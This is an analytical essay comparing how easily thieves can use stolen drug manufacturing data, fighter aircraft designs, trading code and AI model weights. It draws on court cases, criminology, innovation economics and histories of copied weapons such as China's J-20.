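# How usable stolen secrets are: drug data, weapons designs, trading code and AI model weights compared

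## Four kinds of secret and what a thief needs to use them

Companies and governments keep some information secret because it is worth more to them that way. US law treats such information as a trade secret if its owner takes reasonable steps to protect it and it has economic value because others do not know it, as Ghiam and Pauling (2025) explain in *A Practical Guide to Protecting AI Models with Trade Secrets*. A thief can use some secrets the same day, but others require a factory, a licence and several years of work, by which time the information may have lost most of its value. Drug data, weapons designs, trading code and AI model weights differ greatly in how easily a thief can use them, which affects who steals them and how long they need guarding.

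### One item of each kind

Genentech, a Californian biotechnology company in the Roche group, makes the cancer medicine Herceptin. Herceptin is a biologic, a large-molecule drug made in genetically modified living cells. To produce a biologic, a manufacturer needs a cell line, which is a stock of engineered cells that all make the drug, and a process for feeding the cells, recovering and purifying the drug, and testing each batch. Genentech recorded part of its process in a confidential document, the Herceptin v1.1 Cell Culture Technical Reference. The U.S. Department of Justice's *Indictment* (2021) of the two founders of JHL Biotech lists this document among the secrets. JHL, a Taiwanese firm, was developing biosimilars (roughly, generic versions of biologics) of Herceptin and three other Genentech drugs. Prosecutors estimated that Genentech had spent at least $120 million on the procedures,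 tests and know-how for the four drugs, excluding early research and clinical trials.

The fighter aircraft data consist of two documents that reached Su Bin, a Chinese aviation businessman who worked with two Chinese military hackers between 2008 and 2014. One is the flight test plan for Lockheed Martin's F-35, which sets out how many aircraft the company would build for testing, what instruments they would carry and how engineers would test the limits of the design. The plan took 59,959 hours of staff time to write, according to an engineer's declaration attached to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Government's Response to Defendant Su Bin's Position with Respect to Sentencing* (2016). The other is a training presentation of more than 140 pages on the F-22's missile launcher. The launcher ejects missiles from inside the aircraft, because missiles hung from the wings would make it easier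 to detect. The presentation includes mechanical, hydraulic and electrical schematics, and its main author swore that a reader could use it to reverse-engineer much of the work behind the launcher.

The trading code belonged to the bank Goldman Sachs. In high-frequency trading, programs buy and sell securities on opportunities that last fractions of a second. On his last day at Goldman in 2009, a programmer named Sergey Aleynikov uploaded more than 500,000 lines of such a program to a server in Germany, according to Field's *U.S. v. Aleynikov*. The files covered nearly the whole system, including the connections to exchanges, the software that read incoming prices, the trading strategies and the routing of orders. Building a similar system from scratch would cost roughly $10 million and take two years, according to court documents cited in the Berkeley Technology Law Journal's *U.S. v. Aleynikov*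 (2011). The strategies in such systems depend on rules that predict price movements, known as trading signals, which traders call alphas.

The AI secret is the weight file of a large model that a company such as OpenAI or Anthropic keeps on servers it controls, selling access to the model over the internet. Weights are the numbers that a model learns in training. A language model turns text into numbers and combines them with billions of weights, in a fixed sequence of multiplications and additions, to predict the next word. Training repeatedly adjusts the weights until the predictions are good, and the developer then saves the weights in a file. At two bytes each, 500 billion weights take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Anyone with that file, some fairly standard software and enough suitable chips can run the model.

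The training code is the program that adjusts the weights, and the training data are the text and other material it works on. A thief can run the model without either, but would need something like both to build its successor. Algorithmic insights are techniques and know-how that make models better or cheaper to build or run. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) excludes both weights and raw data from this category. An employee can give away an insight in conversation, but could not pass on a terabyte of weights or data that way. The categories overlap slightly, because someone who studies the weights can work out some of the techniques behind them.

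### What the owner loses and what the thief gains

In each case, the thief takes a copy and the owner keeps the original. US courts have struggled with this. A jury convicted Aleynikov in 2010, but a federal appeals court reversed the verdict in 2012 because he had not deprived Goldman of the use of its code, and because Goldman never meant to sell the system, so the code was not part of a product in commerce. New York prosecutors then pursued him under state law. In 2018 the state's highest court held that copying source code can be a crime even if the employer can still use the original (Willkie, *Another Decision in Goldman Code Theft Case*, 2018).

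The owner of a stolen secret stands to lose exclusivity, which costs the owner money only if someone uses the copy. Yihao Pu, a financial engineer, copied software from one trading firm, Tradeworx, and then thousands of files containing the output of trading signals from another, Citadel. He traded on the material in his own account and lost about $40,000. Prosecutors and defence agreed that neither firm had suffered any actual loss, according to Flachsbart, Gurland and O'Brien (2014), in *Yihao Ben Pu's Submission in Aid of Sentencing*. The trial judge still found an intended loss of about $12.2 million, the figure in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Computer Analyst Sentenced To Three Years In Prison For Stealing Trade Secrets*. That is close to the total the two firms said they had spent on development. The appeals court vacated the sentence because the judge's findings did not show that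 Pu meant to cause a loss of that size, according to Justia's summary of *United States v. Pu* (2016).

Dollar figures in such cases can therefore mislead. Prosecutors use the cost of developing a secret because it is easy to document, but it measures neither the owner's loss nor the thief's gain. The gap between the claimed figure and the actual loss or gain was even wider in the case of Yu Xue, a chemist who took documents from the drug company GlaxoSmithKline. The government claimed an intended loss of more than $1 billion, but the firm that Xue and her associates had set up had made no profit and sold no product based on the documents by the time of their arrest, according to Fierce Pharma's *In GSK trade secrets case, appeals court backs short sentences*. Justia's *USA v. Yu Xue* (2022) records that nobody disputed that GlaxoSmithKline had lost nothing so far.

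When weapons designs are stolen, the party that gains and the party that loses can be ones that never deal or compete in a market. Su Bin maintained that he earned nothing from his thefts. Prosecutors estimated the harm at between $1.5 million and $1.9 million by taking seven manuals for the C-17 transport aircraft, a tiny part of the haul, and multiplying the number of pages by the cost of writing a page. The amount China saved is more interesting. Kidwell, in *Cyber espionage for the Chinese government*, a history for the US Air Force's investigative service, writes that the material let China reverse-engineer many aircraft components and save much time and money in research and testing. She does not estimate the saving, and her employer had helped to build the case.

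### The terms of the comparison

Five properties do most of the work in comparing one secret with another.

- *Portability* is how little a thief needs beyond the stolen material itself to get value from it. A list of a rival's customers is highly portable, because whoever holds it can start telephoning that afternoon.
- *Complementary assets* are what the thief must own, buy or hire in order to use the secret, such as factories, approvals, trading connections, chips or skilled staff. Pu's lawyers argued that his files were useless for high-frequency trading without commercial-grade servers at the exchange, which he did not have.
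- *Value density* is value per unit of what the thief must carry out, for instance dollars per gigabyte or per page. The haul described in The Register's *Chinese hacker jailed for shipping aerospace secrets home* (2016) included about 220 megabytes on the F-22 and a claimed 65 gigabytes on the C-17, so if the two sets had been worth the same, the F-22 files would have had about 300 times the value density.
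- *Shelf life* is how long a stolen secret stays worth more than what is freely available, and where someone has measured the decline it makes sense to give it as a half-life. A trading signal that earns half as much after six months, and half of that after six more, has a half-life of six months.
- *Delay to first use* is the time between the theft and the first benefit to the thief. Someone who steals a factory process but must first build the factory has a delay of years.

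The *usable fraction* of a stolen secret is the share of its value left when the thief begins to use it. This depends on both the delay before use and the secret's shelf life. The thief loses nothing from a long delay if the secret keeps its value, or from a short shelf life if they can start at once.

### Four ways to gain from one file

A thief can use the secret, sell it, hand it to a state or extort the owner by threatening to publish it. Pu used what he stole himself. Samarth Agrawal, a programmer at the bank Société Générale, faced trial for taking its trading code with the intent to sell it to a hedge fund. Aleynikov's case falls between use and sale, since he had accepted a job at a start-up, Teza, and uploaded at least two files of Goldman's code to its server. The Justia summary of Pu's appeal treats a sale, or a job with a firm that will use the data, as the normal outcome of such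 thefts and Pu's case as an exception.

Su Bin had more than one of these aims. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Chinese National Pleads Guilty to Conspiring to Hack*, he admitted that he hoped to profit by selling the data, and he and the hackers also wrote reports for the final beneficiaries on its value. The reports went to the headquarters of the Chinese army's general staff. In an email he wrote that the data would help China "stand easily on the giant's shoulders".

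How long a stolen file stays useful can depend on which of these uses the thief has in mind. Lockheed Martin completed the F-35 test plan in August 2001, and Su emailed a Chinese version of it, with some later images added, in May 2012. By then the plan was of little use to anyone hoping to win the F-35 contract, but a country preparing to test its own stealth fighter might still have learned a good deal from it. In trading code, the predictions lose their value long before the software that connects to an exchange does. A company that steals model weights to sell access loses its advantage once an equally good model is free to download, while an attacker who studies the model for weaknesses benefits for as long as people use it. An extortionist can use a secret for as long as its owner fears publication, which may have little to do with whether anyone else could use it.

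### Four common claims

People often sum up the differences between these secrets in four short claims. Each is plausible, but the cases above show where it could fail.

*Stolen drug data are worth little without manufacturing and regulatory approval.* JHL's history supports much of this. The company needed a certificate of good manufacturing practice from Taiwan's drug regulator, and its staff used Genentech documents to write 90 to 100 of the operating procedures the application required, according to the IRS's *Former CEO And COO Of JHL Biotech convicted of conspiracy* (2021). Documents alone were evidently not enough, because JHL also secretly employed a Genentech scientist, paying her through her husband, to answer its researchers' questions. The four biosimilars were still in development after about six years, when JHL settled Genentech's lawsuit in 2019 and agreed to destroy the cell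 lines. But in December 2016, while hiding the thefts, the founders had signed a partnership that brought in about $101 million from the French drug company Sanofi. If investment counts as a benefit, they benefited in much less time than it takes to get a drug approved.

*Weapons designs need an industry.* Even choosing what to steal took expertise. Su went through a 1,467-page file listing and marked 146 files and folders for the hackers to take, then translated some of what they stole and showed C-17 files to experts in China. Building from the drawings would take far more than reading them. The claim that designs need an industry leaves open how much industry is enough, and whether test data save time even for a country that could never copy the whole aircraft.

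The claim that trading code decays within months seems doubtful for the rules that generate the predictions. In a December 2014 filing, Pu's lawyers accepted that Citadel was still using the underlying algorithms more than three years after it had confronted him. They also said that the value of the Citadel files "decays remarkably quickly" and that the numbers had no commercial value beyond the time of their creation, but they were describing the signals' output and had an obvious interest in saying so. The filing does not show how much the algorithms were still earning or how much work Citadel had put into maintaining them.

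A thief who already has the chips can run stolen model weights at once, because the file contains the trained model. The copy does not improve unless the thief can train it further, so it will be superseded once someone publishes a model as good. That could take weeks or years, depending on how fast other developers work.

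## Theory: what makes a secret worth stealing

Criminologists have studied ordinary theft for much longer than the theft of secrets, and some of their findings apply to both. In *Hot Products*, a review for the British Home Office, Ronald Clarke (1999) argued that theft concentrates on a few products because they share six attributes: they are concealable, removable, available, valuable, enjoyable and disposable (easy for the thief to sell).

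### Six attributes of stolen goods

Clarke worked from surveys and from insurance and government records. The British Crime Survey asked nearly 15,000 adults in England and Wales about crimes against them, including those they never reported, and found that burglars favoured cash, jewellery, video recorders and stereos. American trade associations surveyed what shoplifters took. Insurers and governments kept theft figures for each model of car, and in the United States theft claims were twenty times higher for the worst models than for the best. The car figures are the best of this evidence because they cover every model a thief could have taken, while most of the other surveys record only what was stolen. As Clarke points out, owners also lock up what they value most, so a list of stolen goods shows only what thieves both wanted and could reach.

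Clarke was revising a 1979 list by Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson, which described the targets of crime by their value, inertia, visibility and accessibility. They meant it to cover victims of assault as well as property, and they concentrated on the moment of the crime. Clarke merged visibility and accessibility into availability and paid more attention to what thieves do afterwards, when they have to hide the goods, use them or find a buyer.

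He suspected that how much thieves steal depends most on how easily they can dispose of the goods. In one study he cites, police posed as buyers of stolen cars, and car theft in the neighbourhood went up. In another, a thief complained that a stolen video recorder now brought £15 or £20, down from £70 to £80 seven years earlier. The recorder worked as well as ever, but its resale price had fallen because shops now sold new ones for £70 or £80.

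Brian Smith (2014), in *Understanding Shoplifting of Fast-Moving Consumer Goods*, tested the list on 7,468 products from 204 American supermarkets, using a retailer's records of probable thefts. On average, shoplifters took 4.5 items for every 100 sold, but they took almost one of a small memory card for every two sold. Smith had no data on removability, and the other five attributes together accounted for only 29.6% of the variation in theft rates, even though his data were far better than any on stolen secrets. Small size, his measure of concealability, had the strongest link with theft, followed by profit margin, an indirect measure of disposability. Contrary to what the list predicts about availability, shoplifters preferred the rarer products. Smith repeats a warning from earlier users of the list that it is a useful starting point and not a theory that evidence could refute.

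### The attributes applied to secrets

Graeme Newman and Clarke's *Superhighway Robbery* (2003) extended the list to information. According to a library's summary of the book, digital files fit all six attributes: they take up no space, a thief can send them across the world while the original stays in place, and willing buyers are plentiful. This is true of films, games and software, which anyone can use on a home computer, but less true of drug data, weapons designs, trading code and model weights.

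All four kinds of secret are easier to carry off than physical goods, though weights are the bulkiest. Over a connection of 100 megabits per second, the 220 megabytes of F-22 data that Su Bin's group took would transfer in about 18 seconds, and a terabyte of weights in about 22 hours. Clarke retells a story about robbers who stopped holding up silver shipments from Californian mines once the owners cast the metal in 600-pound lumps instead of small ingots. The size of a weight file happens to give its owner a little of the same protection.

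Stolen secrets also differ in how easily the thief can hide them. Clarke notes that car thieves seldom keep a Rolls-Royce for themselves because it would attract attention outside their homes. A drug maker has to describe its process to a regulator, and an air force has to fly a new fighter where others can photograph it, but a trading firm can run stolen code on its own servers without showing it to anybody. Stolen weights are just as easy to hide if the thief uses them privately, but a thief who sells access to the model lets the original developer test it and compare the answers.

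For a secret, availability mostly means that someone within the thief's reach can copy it. Drug and aircraft makers have to share procedures and drawings with the many people who build from them, often including suppliers. A trading firm can keep its code within a small team, and an AI company can serve millions of customers without giving any of them access to the weights. Availability can also mean abundance, which reduces theft because people don't need to steal what they can download, much as abundance reduced theft in Smith's supermarkets.

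A secret's value depends on who holds it and whether they can use part of it. The parts of a five-year-old car can be worth more than the car, which is one reason Clarke gives for the theft of cars of that age. Similarly, a country that could not build an F-22 might still use its hydraulic schematics, and a firm that distrusts another's trading signals might want the software that connects to the exchange. Drug documents can also be useful for purposes other than making the drug they describe. JHL used Genentech's to write operating procedures for its own factory. Model weights are the exception, because half the file is not a partly working model.

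Of Clarke's criteria, enjoyment applies least well to secrets. Clarke argued that many thieves take things they would like to own, and the nearest equivalent for a secret is whether the thief can use it personally. A chemist cannot make a biologic at home. Yihao Pu could trade on the files he took, although he lost money. Someone with stolen weights and enough rented chips could use the model much as a paying customer does, without having to find a buyer.

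Thieves who do want to sell face different markets. A thief with drug data needs a company that makes the same type of drug and will risk a lawsuit. The buyers for weapons designs are mostly governments. There are more trading firms, and a programmer can in effect sell code to one by taking it to a new job there. Model weights have the widest range of possible users, but they are hard to sell twice because the first buyer can pass the file on to everyone else.

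Smith describes later work in which Martin Gill and Clarke separate how easily a thing can be stolen (whether it is concealable, removable and available) from the reward for stealing it (whether it is valuable, enjoyable and disposable). The four secrets differ somewhat in how easy they are to steal, but much more in the reward, mainly because users and buyers need other things besides the file. The economics of innovation is a better guide to those needs than criminology.

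### What the thief must already have

In *Profiting from technological innovation* (1986), the economist David Teece asked why firms that invent something often earn little from it while customers and imitators benefit. He argued that where imitation is easy, the profits may go to the owners of complementary assets rather than the inventor.

Teece's best example is the CAT scanner, which he describes in *Capturing Value From Technological Innovation*, a revised version of the paper. Godfrey Hounsfield, an engineer at the British firm EMI, invented the machine, and EMI introduced it in the United States in 1973. Within six years EMI had lost the lead in the market, and by the eighth year it had left the business. The scanner was more sophisticated than most hospital equipment, so hospitals needed training and servicing, which EMI could not provide. Two rivals, General Electric and Technicare,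 already had the staff and reputation to provide them, and could copy the scanner's essential features from machines on the market. EMI lost the market despite having all the documents, some valid patents and the inventor. A thief with only the documents starts from a worse position, unless the thief already has resources like General Electric's.

Teece sorts complementary assets by how closely they are tied to the invention. Generic assets, such as most of the equipment in a running-shoe factory, serve many purposes. With a specialized asset, either the invention depends on the asset or the asset depends on the invention. With cospecialized assets, each depends on the other, as Mazda's rotary engine and the repair shops that serviced it did. The chips that run a stolen model are close to generic, since a thief can rent them by the hour. A thief can also rent server space near an exchange.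 A biologics plant can make more than one drug, but the operator has to adapt it and prove that it works for each. A fighter needs engines, tooling and suppliers that fit one design and little else.

Firms can rent generic assets by contract but often have to own specialized ones. A supplier that must invest in equipment for a single product may refuse the contract, or may learn the technology and become a competitor. Contracting is even harder for thieves, because they can hardly ask a court to enforce an agreement to exploit a stolen secret, and every partner who knows about the theft is a potential witness.

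Thirty years after the original paper, Teece (2018) found in *Profiting from Innovation in the Digital Economy* that complementary assets still mattered as much. The software for deep learning, the method behind today's AI models, is often free, so a firm needs large amounts of good data and a distinct product to profit from it. A model's weights already incorporate what the developer got from its data, so a thief gets this asset in finished form, but not the product or its customers. Teece also counts new drugs among the few inventions that patents protect well. Permission to sell is therefore a complementary asset for anyone with stolen drug data, and where courts enforce the patents, better manufacturing know-how will not let them start selling sooner.

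A firm can buy equipment and still not understand what it has stolen. In *Absorptive Capacity*, Cohen and Levinthal (1990) use that term for a firm's ability to recognise the value of outside information, assimilate it and apply it commercially. This ability depends largely on what the firm already knows, and firms develop much of it as a by-product of their own research and manufacturing. The argument draws partly on psychology, including evidence that students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned LISP much more effectively than beginners did. Cohen and Levinthal also describe gatekeepers, people who watch for useful information outside the firm and translate it for their colleagues. Su Bin, who selected and translated files, did roughly this job. But a gatekeeper achieves little if colleagues lack the background to understand the information.

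Cohen and Levinthal wrote about lawful learning, but their argument also applies to theft. The rivals best able to use a stolen secret are those closest to developing the same thing themselves, so they gain the shortest head start, meaning the time a thief saves compared with lawful development. A firm far behind would gain the longest head start if it could use the material, but it probably can't. Firms somewhere in the middle therefore probably gain the most.

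The chemist Michael Polanyi observed that "we can know more than we can tell", and scholars call the part that people cannot tell tacit knowledge. The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, quoted in Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb*, contrast it with explicit knowledge, which people can put into words or symbols and therefore store and copy. Teece writes that codified knowledge is more exposed to industrial espionage, while tacit knowledge is hard to transfer unless someone who has it can demonstrate it. This would explain why JHL wanted a Genentech scientist as well as the documents.

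Dennis's *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, a 2013 article in the CIA's journal *Studies in Intelligence*, examines how much difference tacit knowledge makes in building nuclear weapons. The Soviet Union had documents from the spy Klaus Fuchs and still took four years to build a bomb, slightly longer than the Manhattan Project. But Soviet engineers also had to create an entire nuclear industry in that time, so it is hard to tell how much of the delay came from missing skill. The Livermore laboratory, which the US government founded in 1952, didn't have to create an industry. Its designers had access to everything that the older laboratory at Los Alamos had put on paper, and their first two tests still failed. However, they had deliberately chosen unfamiliar designs and materials rather than trying to copy an existing weapon.

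Dennis concludes that a lack of tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons programme, but will make it fail more often at first, cost more and take longer. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) go further in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, arguing that if designers stopped working and trained no successors, nuclear weapons would in an important though qualified sense have been uninvented.

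Which knowledge is tacit also changes over time. Laboratories once needed a technician with "golden hands" to get the polymerase chain reaction (a method of copying DNA) to work, but now they buy a machine for it. Model weights are an extreme case of this change. Nobody can write out how a large model does most of what it does, yet anyone with the hardware can run an exact copy of the file. The skill of training the next model, though, stays with the developer's staff.

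### A simple model of the thief's gain

A single calculation can combine delay, shelf life and the cost of complementary assets. The model below is an illustration made for this comparison and doesn't come from any of the works above. All its numbers are hypothetical.

Suppose that a secret yields value at a rate *v* on the day of the theft to anyone who can use it at once, and that the rate halves every *H* years. After *t* years the rate is *v* × 2^(−*t*/*H*). A thief who starts after a delay *L* therefore starts at *v* × 2^(−*L*/*H*), and the usable fraction is

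2^(−*L*/*H*).

A delay of one half-life leaves half the value, and a delay of two leaves a quarter.

The thief's total is everything the secret yields from *L* onwards. A flow that begins at *v* and keeps halving adds up to *v* × *H*/ln 2, where ln 2, the natural logarithm of 2, is about 0.69. In other words, the whole future of the secret is worth about 1.44 half-lives at the starting rate. The thief gets the usable fraction of that and pays *K* for complementary assets, so the net gain is

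*v* × (*H*/ln 2) × 2^(−*L*/*H*) − *K*.

The table sets *v* at $100 million a year for all four secrets, which is unrealistic but isolates the effect of the other terms.

| Secret | Delay *L* | Half-life *H* | Usable fraction | Total before costs | Cost *K* | Net gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biological drug | 7 years | 10 years | 0.62 | $888 million | $300 million | $588 million |
| Fighter aircraft | 12 years | 15 years | 0.57 | $1,243 million | $5,000 million | −$3,757 million |
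| Trading signal | 6 months | 3 months | 0.25 | $9 million | $2 million | $7 million |
| Model weights | half a month | 4 months | 0.92 | $44 million | $20 million | $24 million |

The usable fraction depends only on the ratio of delay to half-life, so the drug and the fighter keep more than half their value through delays of 7 and 12 years, while the signal loses three-quarters of its value in six months. The totals rank differently. The thief of the weights can use 92% of their value but, before costs, earns only a twentieth of what the drug yields, because the drug's half-life is thirty times as long. The fighter has the highest total but the worst result because of *K*. A government would have to value its copy at about $400 million a year to break even.

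Starting sooner helps most when the half-life is short. If the thief got the signal working in one month instead of six, the total would more than triple, to about $29 million. Halving the drug's delay to three and a half years would raise its total by only 27%. These half-lives are placeholders, but researchers have measured actual ones for trading signals and AI models.

The totals also count a dollar in twenty years as equal to a dollar today. With a discount rate of 10% a year, compounded continuously, the weights lose about 5% of their total, the drug 80% and the fighter 90%. The drug would then bring in $181 million, which would not cover the $300 million in costs even if the thief spread them evenly over the seven years of waiting. A company would probably discount future money this way, but a government that wants a fighter for its own defence might not.

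### Where the model fails

A secret's value often falls all at once. A stolen model may keep nearly all its value until someone releases an equal one for free, and be worth very little the day after. If such a release is equally likely in every month, the formula still gives the right average over many thefts, with *H* as the median time to the release, although a single thief may get far more than the average or nothing. The formula is wrong when people know in advance when the value will change. Someone with stolen drug data may be unable to sell anything until a patent expires, so the value starts at zero and jumps on a date that everyone in the industry can look up.

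The thief's own use can also reduce a secret's value. When two firms trade on the same prediction, each moves the price against the other, so the thief's trading lowers *v* for both and may shorten *H*. Selling access to stolen weights lowers the price of access. Assuming a fixed *v* works better for a secret that one party uses quietly, as a state might use test data for its own aircraft.

A stolen secret may also bring several benefits after different delays. A thief who only needs to impress an investor, as JHL's founders did with Sanofi, has a much smaller *L* and *K* than those in the table.

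The sum leaves out harm to others. Someone who uses stolen weights to break into hospital computers may earn very little but cost the hospitals a great deal. A copied missile launcher may earn its owner nothing and still force a neighbouring country to spend billions on air defence.

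## Histories of copied weapons

Real attempts to copy weapons provide a rough check on the model's hypothetical fighter, with its 12-year delay and $5 billion in costs. *Why China Has Not Caught Up Yet* (Gilli and Gilli, 2019) gives the fullest comparison, between Germany's response to Dreadnought, the British battleship of 1906, and China's attempt to match the American F-22 stealth fighter. Germany caught up within three to five years, while China was still behind after about twenty, even though its hackers had taken American designs on a huge scale. Gilli and Gilli attribute the difference mainly to the growing complexity of weapons.

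### Why complexity slows a copier

Political scientists have often assumed that latecomers enjoy an "advantage of backwardness", an idea from the economic historian Alexander Gerschenkron. A country that copies can skip much of the research, avoid the leader's failed approaches and spend the savings on improvements. Gilli and Gilli accept that copying had this advantage around 1900 but argue that it no longer does for the most advanced weapons.

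A combat aircraft had hundreds of components in the 1930s, tens of thousands in the 1950s and about 300,000 in the 2010s. Any component can interfere with others, so the number of possible faults grows faster than the number of components. Three hundred components form about 45,000 pairs and 300,000 form about 45 billion, though most of those pairs never affect each other. Software has grown even faster, from 1,000 lines of code in the F-4 of 1958 to 1.7 million in the F-22 and 5.6 million in the F-35.

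Complementary assets have become more specialized as a result. During the First World War, a car maker could start making aircraft with much the same tools and workers, and Rolls-Royce was delivering a reliable aircraft engine within a year of starting. Civilian factories are much less help in building a stealth aircraft, because three screws standing less than an eighth of an inch above the surface can make it visible to radar. The Soviet Union had a similar problem with submarines. It learned from John Walker's spy ring how the US Navy made its quiet propellers, but Soviet milling machines were not accurate enough to cut them.

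The know-how has also spread across more people, and much of it is tacit. A team of 50 engineers designed the F-117, the first stealth attack aircraft, while more than 6,000 worked on the F-35, so a single defector could pass on only a fraction of what the builders know. Even the original owner can lose the know-how. When the United States tried to remake a material code-named Fogbank for its nuclear warheads, few records of the process survived and most of the experts had left. Remaking it took ten years and more than $90 million.

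Mauro Gilli said in an interview with Gady (2019), *Andrea and Mauro Gilli on Why China Can't Steal Its Way*, that stolen designs may be out of date, leave out how to make a material, or contain instructions that make no sense to anyone who wasn't there. He still thought having the designs was much better than not having them.

### Germany and the Dreadnought

Dreadnought had the firepower of two or three older battleships, and its turbines made it faster than any of them. It made every existing battleship obsolete, including Britain's. Germany had bought most of its warships from Britain until 1876, and had little more than a decade of serious experience building them.

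The German navy knew of the all-big-gun idea from 1903 but kept working on obsolete designs until late 1905, because Admiral Tirpitz, who ran the naval programme, feared that costlier ships would lose him support at home. He also obstructed German research on turbines.

Once Germany committed itself, its civilian industry closed the gap with Britain. By 1910–11 German firms were building modern turbines, some of them better than British ones. Six inches of armour from the steelmaker Krupp gave about as much protection as eight inches from a British competitor. The German navy bought a British rangefinder to test against its own new instrument and found the two about equal. At the Battle of Jutland in 1916, German ships hit with 2.3% of their shells and British ships with 2.45%.

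The Dreadnought case is weaker evidence about the theft of secrets than it looks. Gilli and Gilli themselves report that Germany had limited access to British technology and often ignored what it did learn. Germany matched Dreadnought chiefly by building its own equivalents, which shows how low the industrial barrier was but not how much stolen British drawings would have added.

### The Soviet atomic bomb

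The Soviet atomic bomb is an example of theft that worked. The Soviet Union had to build a nuclear industry, but it still tested a bomb in August 1949, four years after the first American test. Historians usually estimate that Klaus Fuchs's documents and other espionage saved it one or two years.

*The Temporal Limits of Technological Advantage* (Brow, 2017), a thesis for the US Air Force's Air University, compares how long countries kept their lead in early-warning radar, atomic weapons and stealth. Brow calls the American nuclear lead relatively short and the lead in stealth unusually long. He looks for the reasons in politics, industrial capacity, secrecy and how well each country fitted the technology into its forces.

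Complexity is probably only part of the reason. Weapons also differ in how good a copy must be to be useful. A country's first atomic bomb has to explode, but a crude one deters an enemy nearly as well as a refined one. A stealth fighter has to stay hidden from radars that other countries keep improving, so a copy that is 90% as good may be visible at a range where the original is not.

### China's stealth fighters

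China began work on a stealth fighter in the late 1990s. At the time, it could assemble modern foreign aircraft but had experience producing only Soviet designs from the 1950s and 1960s. It tested the resulting fighter, the J-20, in 2010 and put it into service in 2017, about twenty years after the project began. The F-22 also took about twenty years and entered service in 2005, 12 years before the J-20.

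China had a great deal of help. Gilli and Gilli report that Chinese hackers entered Pentagon servers in 2007, 2009 and 2011 and accessed about 50 terabytes of data, including designs of stealth fighters. China also obtained an F-117 that came down in Serbia in 1999. Israel had provided know-how on avionics (aircraft electronics), and Russia had licensed its Su-27 fighter to China and trained Chinese workers to build it.

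The engine was the worst bottleneck. A fighter like the F-22 needs engines that can keep it above the speed of sound without afterburners, which burn extra fuel for thrust. China spent about $22 billion on developing its own fighter engine between 2010 and 2015, and in 2015 one exploded in a ground test. China's J-20 entered service with older, weaker Chinese engines, and three of the four J-20s that performed at the 2018 Zhuhai air show used Russian ones. An earlier Chinese fighter derived from the Su-27 reportedly needed an engine overhaul every 30 hours at one point, compared with every 400 hours for the Russian original.

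Gilli and Gilli also criticise the airframe. The J-20 has canards, small wings ahead of the main ones, which steady the aircraft but make it easier to detect on radar from the front. Designers can improve a poor basic layout only a little once they have chosen it, so China had to work through its own cycle of prototypes and tests. The evidence on software is thin. Gilli and Gilli inferred from Chinese media reports of trouble with the flight controls that the software for combining data from different sensors, which is harder to write, must be further behind.

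They estimate that a J-20 costs $100–120 million and an F-22 $143 million, and call this a saving of 14 to 20%, but those prices give a saving of 16 to 30%. Neither range includes each country's development spending, where a thief would expect to save the most.

Timing is a bigger difficulty, because the J-20 was already being tested in 2010. The last of the Pentagon thefts came too late to shape its basic layout, as did some of Su Bin's stolen files, including the F-35 test plan he emailed in 2012. The stolen material could still have helped with materials, software, later versions or other aircraft. But many of the blueprints may have arrived after the J-20 was designed, so it is hard to treat the first J-20's flaws as proof that stolen blueprints are of little use.

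Gilli and Gilli compare copying a foreign weapon with restarting production of one's own. In 2017 the US Air Force estimated that resuming production of the F-22, which had stopped in 2011, would cost $10 billion, a quarter of the cost of procuring another 194 aircraft. The United States had every document and many of the people. Much of the bill was probably for tools and suppliers rather than forgotten knowledge, but a foreign copier would have to pay for those too.

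### Arguments over the thesis

Political scientists most often objected that a country with enough political will finds a way. Andrea and Mauro Gilli told Gady that engineers and defence managers had mostly agreed with them. They also said that some production skills take decades to acquire, however badly a government wants them. China had been working on this type of engine since the 1980s.

Before Gilli and Gilli's article appeared, Michael Horowitz, who studies how military innovations spread, had warned that closer links with civilian industry might make military technology increasingly "lootable". Gilli and Gilli specifically criticized that view because stealth and similar technologies often have no civilian use. Horowitz and Shahryar Pasandideh's reply and Gilli and Gilli's response were both published in Horowitz, Pasandideh and colleagues (2019), *Correspondence*.

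Another critic, Robert Farley, pointed out that China was behind the United States in stealth but ahead of everyone else. In The Diplomat's *China's Rise and Modern Military Technology* (2019), Gilli and Gilli answered that this showed how slowly stealth spreads, since a Soviet physicist had published the science of reducing radar reflections in 1962 and American professors had been publishing engineering details since the 1980s. Gilli and Gilli added that being second-best at stealth is of little use against the best detection, because a tiny defect makes the aircraft detectable. That argument holds for a duel with an F-22, but it matters less against the air forces of China's neighbours, most of which had no stealth fighters in 2019.

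James Lewis, of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, had given Congress's commission on China a more favourable view of espionage five years earlier. In *Factors influencing the advancement of China's military technology* (Lewis, 2014), he testified that manufacturing was no longer an obstacle to Chinese weapons production. Western aircraft companies with joint factories in China had taught its workers to machine, weld and assemble to international standards. He thought China was now weak in applied research instead, except in a few areas such as missiles, and he too said it still struggled with jet engines.

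Lewis judged that without espionage China would probably have needed years longer to produce a stealth fighter. He did not say how many years or how he reached that judgement. His account of what the hackers took is more useful. Contractors' databases record design changes, test results and how engineers overcame production problems, so they preserve some of the experience that Gilli and Gilli regard as hard to write down. A log of failed tests, for example, shows which shapes not to try for a part, information that is missing from a blueprint of the final design. Lewis added that such records had become more valuable to China as it trained people who could understand them, which is again the argument about absorptive capacity.

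### Chinese fighters in 2026

China now has roughly 500 J-20s by open-source estimates (Balestrieri, 2026, *China Has an Estimated 500 J-20 Stealth Fighters*), while the United States built only 187 F-22s. The comparison leaves out the F-35, but it shows that China can produce stealth fighters in quantity. A second type, the J-35, has taken off from the carrier Fujian by electromagnetic catapult, and a newer heavy stealth jet, the J-36, is in testing (Trevithick, 2026, *China's Recent J-36 Heavy Stealth Tactical Jet Testing Offers New Insights*).

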